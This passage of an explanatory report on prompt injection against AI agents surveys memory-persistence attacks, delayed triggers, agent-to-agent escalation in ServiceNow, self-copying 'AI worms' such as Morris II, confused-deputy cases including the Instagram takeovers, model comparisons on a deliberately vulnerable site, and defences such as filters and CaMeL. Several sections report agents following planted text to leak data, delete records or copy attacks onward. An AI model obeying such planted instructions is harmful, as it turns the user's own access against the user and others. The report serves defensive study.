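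- The judge, and how often its verdicts match those of people. On GPT-5, the choice of judge moved Foot-in-the-Door from 71.1% to 12.0%.
- The definition of success, including whether a partial answer counts and whether the rate refers to one try or to the best of several. For an agent, it should also say whether the forbidden tool call is enough or the user has to receive the data.

Researchers should also run the same attacker limited to one turn. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much of the result came from the conversation and how much from a well-written first message.

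## Attacks that persist across sessions and spread between agents

Closing a conversation usually ends an attack on it, because the harness starts the next conversation with a fresh context. An attack can last longer if the product saves the attacker's text in its memory, if the text takes effect only after the user does something later, or if one agent hands the work to another with different permissions. If an agent can also send the text to other people's agents, the attack may spread.

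### Instructions saved in memory

Many assistants have a long-term memory, a set of short notes that the harness adds to the context of every new conversation. If Maria mentions that she is vegetarian, her assistant can use this when it suggests a restaurant next month. The model saves notes by calling a tool, so text planted by an attacker can lead it to save a note that serves the attacker.

In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that persisted across conversations in ChatGPT's Mac app. His Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes a user who asks ChatGPT about a web page or document containing planted text. ChatGPT saves the attacker's instructions as a memory. In every later conversation, it adds the user's messages and its own replies to the address of an invisible image, and the app sends them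 to the attacker's server by loading the image. EchoLeak sent data out in a similar way but could reach only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, while in this attack the attacker also received whatever the user typed from then on.

The user couldn't see the image but could find the instructions in the list of saved memories. Rehberger advised people to check this list regularly. They could also use temporary chats, which ignored the memory.

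OpenAI had added a check on outside images in December 2023, but it protected only the web version of ChatGPT. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent the full demonstration in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped leaks through images, but web pages could still write to the memory, so an attacker could still save false information or instructions to get data out another way.

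In January 2026 the security company Radware demonstrated another attack on ChatGPT's memory, called *ZombieAgent*. The attacker plants instructions in a file that the user shares with ChatGPT. Once the instructions are in memory, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers each of the user's questions. In the demonstration, the task was to leak sensitive data.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish text planted in memory from text planted in an email or document, which does nothing until a search retrieves it. They write that text in memory is guaranteed to become active again. Strictly speaking, the model is only guaranteed to receive the text again and may not follow it, but each new conversation gives the attacker another chance.

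Some agents also save records of past jobs, where an attack may be harder to recognise. Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes MemoryGraft, a test in which an agent stored malicious procedures as examples of successful work, then imitated them on similar tasks. In another test, attacks using just three false records, written as technical facts, incident reports or company policies, had success rates of up to 85.9%. Someone searching the memory for suspicious commands could easily miss a false company policy. Both tests were simulated, and clearing the stored records removes this kind of attack without changing the model.

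### Instructions that wait for the user

An attacker can also plant an instruction for the assistant to act on only after the user takes some ordinary step, such as thanking it. The instruction stays in the conversation's context until the user's own message triggers it.

A delayed instruction can get round a defence used in some harnesses, which fix an agent's plan before the agent reads outside content so that the content can't add new actions. When the user sends another message, the agent makes a new plan, and the delayed instruction may still be in its context. According to Brodt and colleagues, the calendar attacks on Gemini used this method.

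Suppose Maria asks her assistant for a summary of her calendar, reads it and types "thanks", and the assistant then opens the windows. She would notice the windows opening but might not connect this with an invitation that the assistant read earlier. Anyone who investigated only her last message would find nothing wrong with it.

An instruction in long-term memory could stay inactive much longer, and its trigger could come from a different person. Matsuoka describes an invented case in which a shared memory record contains an instruction for a company's agents to delete files when a certain combination of subjects comes up. Months later, a routine-looking email mentions those subjects. A filter would have little reason to block the email, which would be harmless to an agent without the record. Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 of an attack completing this whole sequence.

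### From one agent to another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share a task. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed how an attacker could exploit this.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorted and summarised tickets, while the other could read and change records. He also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with planted text in its description. When the administrator had the sorting agent process the ticket, the text led it to recruit the other agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello had filed, where the ordinary user could read them.

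The attack stayed in the ticket until the administrator's routine request triggered it. By default, the agents use the permissions of whoever starts the conversation, so they followed the planted text with an administrator's access. In further tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to email data outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

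Three default conditions let the agents work together: the available models supported the feature, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same channel in the same team, and it made newly published agents discoverable to their team. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Costello called the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

Those defaults weren't enough for the attack to succeed. According to AppOmni, the agents' tools also had to be able to run without a person's approval. A setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval is off by default, although a company can also allow this for individual tools. If approval had been required, the administrator would have seen a request to copy one ticket into another and might have wondered why sorting a ticket required that. Otherwise, the administrator would have had to check the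 agents' activity or notice the changed ticket to discover the attack. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its account is specific enough for customers to check their own settings.

### The promptware model

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for attacks like these. They propose "promptware", meaning prompts that work like malicious software. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain", a model that security teams use to find where they can interrupt an intruder. The last column of the table shows how many of their 36 cases, dating from February 2023 to January 2026, include each stage.

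| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's training or instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The product keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
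| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or people | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attack has the effect the attacker wanted | 36 |

Attackers can skip stages or combine them, and no case includes more than five. In one of the two cases with command and control, Rehberger saved a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly check a GitHub page for new commands. He could then change the attack without planting anything else.

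Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the 3 cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–26. These counts add up to 22 cases that reached four stages, although the paper's abstract says at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. The trend is uncertain because the paper covers only three cases from 2023 and uses a list of prominent cases instead of a random sample.

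The stages are also easier to reach than their names suggest. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because its email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, which the researchers classify as persistence. By that standard, most email attacks have some persistence, even if the attacker sends only one message and the victim asks only one question.

All 22 cases with four or more stages come from researchers' tests and demonstrations. Many involved real products, so they support the claim that such attacks are possible, but none is a known attack on a real victim. The clearest loss of money in the list is the $47,000 that the AI agent Freysa handed over in November 2024, in a public game where players tried to talk it into releasing its funds. The winning attempt had only three stages. The paper also mentions AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot that lost about $100,000, as an example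 of theft by promptware. But the headline of one of the two news reports it cites attributes the loss to unauthorised access to a dashboard, which may not have involved a prompt.

The Cline compromise happened after the period the researchers studied. It is a better example of a multistage attack in real use, though its later stages relied on ordinary credentials and release software.

The comparison with malware helps explain why two products that run the same model can carry very different risks. Planted text has fewer ways to survive or spread in a product that has no long-term memory and can't send messages. The comparison also explains why deleting the original email may not be enough, since someone may have to clean the memory too. But ordinary malware generally does the same thing each time it runs on a suitable computer, whereas planted text may work in one conversation and fail in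 the next. Some attackers could avoid this uncertainty by using a prompt only to get into a computer and then installing ordinary malware, as researchers did in several of the demonstrations.

### Text that copies itself

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that behaved similarly, forwarding a planted instruction to its contacts. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi developed the idea further in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and called their attack Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

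Morris II depends on text that leads a model to repeat it. The researchers write this as G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x, where G is the model and ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. The model receives the self-copying text x among other text, w and y, and outputs a harmful payload followed by x. With an assistant that drafts replies using old emails, the attack could spread like this:

1. The attacker emails Maria, and her assistant stores the email.
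2. The accountant writes to her, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email while looking for material for a reply.
3. The model drafts a reply that contains private information from the context and a copy of the planted text.
4. The accountant's assistant stores the reply, and the same thing can happen there.

This version spreads only when a new message leads the assistant to retrieve the stored email. In another version, an image with planted text led the assistant to pass the image on immediately. To avoid releasing a worm, Cohen and colleagues tested both versions on software they had written, using virtual machines on their own laptops.

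*Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises a revised study published in January 2025. In one setup, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant infected another assistant. In a test with 20 successive transfers, the malicious text kept copying itself and leaking data nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The leaked data went to other people in the chain, not necessarily to the attacker. In some setups, a person had to send the assistant's draft.

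A worm spreads widely only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose an infected assistant writes 20 messages before someone cleans it, and one in five of those messages would infect the recipient's assistant if it is the same kind. If all the recipients use that kind, the assistant infects four others on average. If only one in ten does, the average is 0.4 (20 × 0.1 × 0.2) and the worm dies out. Matsuoka adds that two types of agent can keep a worm going by infecting each other, even if neither type could do so alone.

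Later tests used more capable agents. Matsuoka describes a test on OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed. A single message led an OpenClaw agent to save the attack in a file it loaded at startup and pass the attack to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, but not when a sandbox kept the agent from changing files on the host computer. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI also found self-copying injections in its own simulations. Agents copied the injected text into their emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools.

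The security researcher Håkon Måløy demonstrated self-copying text in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes instructions written in tiny white text on a white background. A reader wouldn't normally see them, although changing the text's colour and size should reveal them. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file. People then spread the attack further by reusing that file.

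As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an outbreak of self-spreading prompt injection, but there have been attacks with some of the same features. *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* describes malicious software packages, found in February 2026, that added MCP servers with hidden instructions to developers' AI tools. The packages included a worm, but it apparently spread as ordinary code. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* reports that researchers found hidden injections in 506 posts, or 2.6% of their sample, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These were attempts, and the posts don't establish that any agent passed the instructions on.

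"AI worm" can also mean a model that copies itself onto other devices. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports a warning from Anthropic about such models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with a related kind of worm, which uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer. On an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to about 20 on average. This worm exploits weaknesses in the computers and doesn't need an assistant to read a planted instruction.

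## The confused deputy and the misuse of an agent's permissions

Planted text can't give an agent access it doesn't already have. The attack on ServiceNow worked because an administrator's agents could open confidential tickets, and the attack on Comet worked because the user was logged in to Gmail. In both cases the attacker got a program to use its permissions on his behalf. This problem is older than language models, and the standard example involves a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

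### The compiler and the billing file

The example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some minor details.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used and wrote these statistics to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

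The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The obvious repairs all had drawbacks. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. Blocking writes to only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend the block to each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became unsafe when Tymshare later gave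 the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions for the customer's files and its own permissions for the statistics. The compiler had no way to specify which permissions a request should use, so the operating system allowed the request if either set permitted it.

The compiler's permission to write in SYSX is an example of ambient authority, meaning permission that applies no matter who caused the request. Hardy doesn't use this term, but later writing about his story does, including Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy*. Maria's email assistant also has ambient authority, because its harness attaches the same access token to every call to the mail server, whether the call began with her request or with a sentence in a stranger's email.

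### A request that carries its own permission

Tymshare first tried letting a program specify which authority it was using. If the compiler tried to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the operating system would deny access. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and permissions also covered things other than files, so this solution became complicated.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so knowing its name doesn't help. The compiler holds a separate capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. Hardy had a commercial reason to recommend capabilities, because he worked for Key Logic, whose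 operating system was built around them, but his argument doesn't depend on that product.

Suppose Maria's assistant worked this way. When she asked it to find the accountant's latest email and accept his proposed time, it would get permission only to read his messages and send him one reply. If his email contained a planted instruction to forward invoices to an outside address, the assistant would not have permission to forward them, even if the model tried to follow the instruction.

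This is harder to arrange for an agent than it would have been for the compiler. Someone or something has to translate Maria's sentence into a set of permissions, and if the model does this after reading her email, planted text can influence the result. The compiler also ran separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so it could easily have declared which authority it needed. A language model has no such separation, so planted text could lead it to declare the wrong authority.

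A capability also doesn't control how the agent uses it. An agent permitted to issue one refund to one buyer can still issue the wrong amount.

### Three ways to borrow an agent's access

In most of the attacks on office assistants, browsers and coding agents, outside content steers an agent that has the user's permissions, while the attacker has few or none. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, hidden text could lead a reviewer's agent into projects that the attacker couldn't open. On Kiro, a web page led the agent to change its own settings. Checking the user's identity more carefully doesn't help, because the request comes from the user's own agent.

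**A user steers a shared agent that has wider access than the user does.** The attacker can type to the agent directly, so they don't need to plant instructions in content the agent reads. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's public chatbot that looked up orders for customers. Anyone could give it an order number and ask for the buyer's contact details. The chatbot passed the number to the order database, which returned the record without checking whether the person asking had placed the order.

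Every order number had the same three letters followed by six digits, and nothing limited the number of requests, so an attacker could try one number after another. The chatbot disclosed other customers' email addresses and full shipping details. Sumit Shah, who found the flaw, described it in a November 2025 article, and the case counts as a product demonstration. The simulated medical clerk in the Gray Swan competition had a similar weakness.

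**One service passes its credentials to another.** Suppose a company's expense assistant can read every employee's receipts. It uses a separate service to translate foreign receipts, and gives that service its own access token to fetch the files. An employee then asks the translation service for a colleague's receipt. The file store returns it, because the token covers all receipts and nothing in the request identifies the employee. Anyone who breaks into the translation service can also get all the receipts. A token limited to one employee's files would prevent the employee from getting a colleague's receipt and reduce what an intruder could get.

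A related problem arises when a service keeps powerful credentials and trusts whatever its caller sends. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe such a flaw, found by Snyk Labs, in an MCP server that runs commands on Amazon's cloud. A caller could make the server run an extra command after the intended one (CVE-2025-5277). Outsiders often can't reach such a server, because it runs on a programmer's computer or inside a private network. But the programmer's coding assistant can, and text planted in a project file could lead the assistant to add the extra command to an ordinary request. The server would run both commands with its own permissions, and might also expose cloud resources if it held credentials for them.

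### Prompt injection without a confused deputy, and the reverse

Many attacks combine prompt injection with a confused deputy, but either can occur alone. In 2022, Riley Goodside's text led GPT-3 to abandon a translation. This was a prompt injection because the text changed the output, but the model had no tools and no access to anyone's data, so there were no permissions to misuse. Similarly, the planted record led a chatbot to tell job-seekers there were no vacancies. The chatbot read a database it was supposed to read and gave a false answer, but it didn't open or change anything on the attacker's behalf.

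Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy decades before prompt injection existed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a more recent example in which the attacker needs no prompt injection to misuse the user's permissions. A user who is logged in to an AI browser visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send a request to the service that stores the assistant's long-term memory. The browser automatically attaches the user's login, so the service saves the attacker's note as if the user had approved it.

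Web developers know this method as cross-site request forgery. The browser is the deputy, and the model reads nothing until later, perhaps when the user asks where to send a payment and the assistant retrieves a note with the attacker's cryptocurrency address. The note could contain an instruction, but a false statement about who owns the address would be enough. The researchers constructed this scenario and did not test it on a product.

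The shop's chatbot is harder to classify. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the customer's question a prompt injection, but it is a plain request for contact details, and the chatbot's job was to answer questions about orders. A model that perfectly resisted planted instructions might still have answered, so the missing check on the order database matters more than whether the question counts as a prompt injection.

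### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool that could reset passwords. Instagram's owner, Meta, described the attacks in notices to US state attorneys general.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, concerns High Touch Support, a tool that let people locked out of their accounts request a password reset link. The system should have checked that the email address they gave matched the one on the account before sending the link, but a bug prevented it from doing this properly. An attacker could request a link for someone else's account and receive it at his own email address. After changing the password, he could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

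Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. It disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links that the faulty process had produced. It then required people to verify their identity before using any account that might be affected. The entry for Meta in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 17 April as the date of the breach, more than six weeks before the discovery. The problem may have started even earlier, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cites a report that people on Telegram had been discussing the vulnerability since March.

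The Maine entry lists 20,225 people as affected. In its letter, Meta says the 37 people it counted in Nebraska were those whose passwords the tool had reset, who didn't have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably accessed. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of those people may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total of 20,225, which is reasonable if Meta used the same method for every state. Some other reports present the total as a minimum. For example, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* gives the number as "at least 20,225".

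Internal Meta documents list a larger number of affected accounts, roughly 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached, according to Isaac and Tan (2026) in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. This may be consistent with the count for the attorneys general, which leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication and those that no attacker seems to have entered. But Isaac and Tan don't explain what "affected" covers.

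The documents also record more than 3,500 accounts whose usernames the attackers took and changed. These are unlikely to be cases of people recovering their own accounts, so 3,500 is a firmer minimum for the number of takeovers. If Meta's records are complete, the true number is probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

The attackers posted pro-Iranian messages on the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and on the account of a senior official in the US Space Force. They also took short usernames, which can sell for a lot of money. Meta doesn't know what personal information they saw, but it could have included private messages. The case still counts as confirmed harm because Meta reported the breach and the attackers used some of the accounts publicly.

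### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

News reports mostly described the attack as something people did to a chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that attackers had learned how to "trick" Meta's AI support assistant. 404 Media described the method more plainly in its headline, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*.

Both reports relied on videos and screenshots that the attackers had shared on Telegram. In one video, the attacker made his connection appear to come from near the account owner's home. He then gave the chatbot the owner's username and his own email address and asked it to link the two. The chatbot sent his address a code that he could use to reset the password. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reports that the news site TechCrunch confirmed that a code had reached an attacker's inbox.

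Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attackers. Engadget wrote that they could take over accounts even with this protection. Meta says the protection prevented the login, and according to Krebs on Security, the people who released the video said the same. The protection probably worked, since Meta and the attackers had little reason to make the same false claim.

Meta denied that the chatbot was at fault. It wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". A spokesperson, Andy Stone, told The New York Times that some internal checks had failed but that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

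Meta had an obvious interest in this explanation. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that Meta had introduced an AI agent for business customers that same week and had said in March that it was rigorously testing its support systems. Outsiders can't check the explanation without seeing the code and the chatbot's instructions, but it is plausible. A sensible design would have the chatbot collect an email address and leave ordinary software to compare it with the one on file. If that comparison failed, the chatbot could have worked as designed while helping an attacker.

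The explanation means that the mistake was in the software around the model, but it doesn't clear Meta of responsibility. Someone connected the tool to password resets, and for more than six weeks nobody at the company noticed that it accepted the wrong addresses.

The case fits the confused-deputy pattern under either account. Meta's recovery system had permission to reset passwords on other people's accounts, and the attacker, who didn't, got the system to do it for him by asking. If the chatbot was supposed to refuse unfamiliar addresses but accepted one, the chatbot was the deputy. If it correctly passed the address to software that failed to check it, the deputy was the recovery system as a whole.

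Account recovery is especially exposed to this problem. Normally, a website can limit a person's requests to the account they have logged in to. Someone who is locked out can't log in, so the recovery tool has to use its own authority on behalf of a person who hasn't yet proved who they are. Without the check against the email address on file, the tool had little evidence of identity except the person's apparent location, which an attacker could fake.

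The takeovers are much weaker evidence about prompt injection. The attacker in the video made the kind of request the tool was built to handle, but for somebody else's account. He didn't hide an instruction, claim special authority or tell the model to ignore its rules. Willison (2026) wrote that the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection.

If Meta's explanation is correct, a web form with the same missing check would have been just as vulnerable, and a model that resisted every known injection wouldn't have helped. A working check would have stopped the attack whatever anyone typed to the chatbot. If the press accounts are correct and the chatbot was persuaded to break a rule, the case is slightly more relevant to models, but nobody has published that rule. The 20,225 people therefore shouldn't be counted as prompt-injection victims.

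Meta said it would fix the check before reopening the tool and review similar recovery systems. Isaac and Tan report that, according to internal documents, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and to leave the other products running.

### When the back end trusts the model

Outsiders can't rerun the Instagram attack with another model to find out how much the chatbot mattered. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian made this kind of comparison in an August 2026 study, using TicketOracle, a website they had built to be vulnerable. Its assistant answered questions about concerts and could fetch information from a web address. The site's software would fetch any address the model supplied.

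The same server also ran administrative pages for viewing user records and deleting users or events. These pages required no password, because only programs on the server could reach them. An outsider couldn't open them, but the assistant's fetching tool could, because it ran on the server. Web developers call this weakness server-side request forgery. It is the same problem Hardy described, except that the tool's access came from running on the server, while the compiler's came from a permission it had been given.

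The researchers tried four attacks through the chat window on seven models, with ten attempts each. The attacker supplied the address to fetch. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Model | Finding out which services run on the server | Reading private user records | Making a change, such as deleting a user | Making a change that returns no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
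| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The website was equally unsafe in every row, so the differences come from the models. These differences don't follow the seriousness of the attack very closely. For example, Gemini never helped the attacker find out which services were running, but it made the unauthorised change every time.

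These are simulated tests, and the numbers are less precise than they look. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, so earlier replies could influence later ones. Claude's refusals, for example, became shorter as the request was repeated. In the first three attacks, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant also reported the result to the attacker, so a model that opened the private records but didn't repeat them would have scored zero. The researchers also didn't try to improve their attacks on the models that resisted, so models that scored zero may still be vulnerable to a more determined attacker.

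Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. After that, none of the direct attacks worked on any model. They next tried to get round the list by planting a concert review which claimed that an administrative page was now on it. When an innocent user asked what people thought of the concert, Llama, unlike the other six models, opened the page and included private records in its answer in all ten attempts.

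Without the list, a planted review had worked on Llama in six of ten attempts and on GPT-oss in five. The researchers conclude that the added rules made the attack on Llama more successful. They may be right, but they had also changed the review to deal with the new rules, and the difference is only four attempts. The result does show that a list in the prompt can't reliably keep a model away from a forbidden address.

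Other back-end systems also wrongly trust text because it came from the company's own model. In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that DeepSeek's chat website would run code in the model's answers, which could expose the user's login token. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed a model's answer to software for filling in page templates, which ran commands hidden in the answer. Neither system could safely handle text from strangers, who were able to supply it through the model.

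On TicketOracle, the site could have asked the model only for the name of a concert and built the address itself, so the model could not have requested an administrative page. A developer who tested the existing version with Claude Opus 4.6 would have seen all these attacks fail and might have thought the site was secure. Switching to Llama to save money would then have exposed the user records, with no change to the site's code.

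## What defences change and what they leave open

TicketOracle relied on its choice of model, but developers can also train a model or label the text it receives, put filters around it, or limit what the harness and the back-end systems do with its output. Training, labels and filters make an attack less likely to work. A limit in ordinary software can rule out an action whatever the model outputs, but somebody has to foresee the action, and the user often loses something useful too.

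### Training and labels

A developer can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt and the user's request outrank anything in a retrieved document. Wallace and colleagues introduced this idea as the "instruction hierarchy". Ahmed and colleagues report that training on it made models more resistant to conflicting instructions from less trusted sources. A company that builds on another developer's model usually can't do this training itself and has to rely on that developer.

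Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both add little overhead, and neither limits what the user can do.

### Filters

A filter is usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's message, retrieved documents, or the main model's answer and tool calls. It has to read the whole conversation to catch an attack like Crescendo.

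Ahmed and colleagues combined a filter on the user's message, a ranking of the context by source, and a check on the answer. In their simulated test, this defence cut the attack success rate to 11.3%. That was 27.3 percentage points lower than with the best single layer, which implies that about 39% of attacks got past that layer. The combined defence added little delay, a median of 61 milliseconds, but it also flagged 4.8% of harmless samples.

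A filter that wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless emails could be a serious problem in a real mailbox. If 10,000 emails include 10 attacks and the filter catches 9 of them, it also raises about 480 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If the product blocks everything the filter flags, the user loses hundreds of ordinary emails, and if it asks the user each time, the user will probably stop reading the warnings. Making the filter less strict reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through.

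### What happened when attackers adapted

Most published tests of these defences use a fixed collection of old attacks, but a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the particular defence they face. The original tests of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

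The table gives the range for each kind of defence, taken from the paper's chart as reproduced in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of fixed or weak attacks | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and other changes to the prompt | 3 | 0–28% | 95–99% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 5–62% | 96–100% |
| Filters | 4 | 0–26% | 71–94% |
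| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 0% | 80–89% |

Some of these figures differ from the paper's text, which gives a success rate as low as 1% for fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences, because they mostly kept each defence's original test, and some of those tests involved jailbreaks while others involved prompt injection. So the PIGuard filter isn't necessarily the best of the 12 defences, even though automated attacks had their lowest success rate against it (71%).

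The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. In a subset of scenarios that both the contestants and the automated attack attempted, the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The contestants succeeded in all of them, but a scenario counted as broken if even one contestant succeeded.

These results show whether a determined attacker can find a way through, but they don't measure the chance that one email to Maria will work. The automated attacks had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and in the tests of filters they also received the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails Maria gets none of this from her assistant, but he can practise on his own copy of the same product and send her only the version that worked.

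Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their attacks also got past several filters combined.

Newer models may resist injection better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with an added filter. But the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, not against the new defence. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

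### CaMeL: planning before reading

None of the 12 defences worked by taking permissions away from the model that reads outside text. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does. It develops a design Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

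1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never receives the email's text.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts an address from the email and returns it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with a record of who may read it.
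5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send to a known address immediately but ask the user about an unknown one.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward invoices, nothing happens, because the program has no step for that. Planted text could still lead the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, even though both models are following their instructions as well as they can. Willison's original design had no protection against this. CaMeL adds the tags and the policy so that the interpreter can stop the reminder from going to the wrong person.

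CaMeL's tags, which it calls capabilities, differ slightly from Hardy's capabilities. They describe a piece of data, and a policy determines what the agent may do with it. But both designs leave the decision to software that doesn't follow instructions in planted text.

### What CaMeL costs

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Two teams that reran CaMeL found a much larger loss.

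*SecureClaw* (2026) reports results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when no attack was present. SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, completed 59 of those tasks, but some attacks got through its defences.

The 29 tasks don't directly measure how much usefulness an agent loses with CaMeL, because an agent with no defence would also fail some of the 97. The researchers also had a rival system to promote and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. Still, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a competing design, reports a collapse in usefulness when its researchers ran CaMeL with its policies switched on. The loss probably depends a lot on the planning model and the policies, so anyone considering CaMeL should measure it on their own tasks.

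Some loss of capability is hard to avoid. A planning model that can't read the data has to write its program without knowing what the email contains, which works for "send Bob a reminder" but not for "deal with whatever is urgent". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) reports that 11 researchers deliberately accepted a similar loss in their secure designs, which prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

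### What CaMeL leaves open

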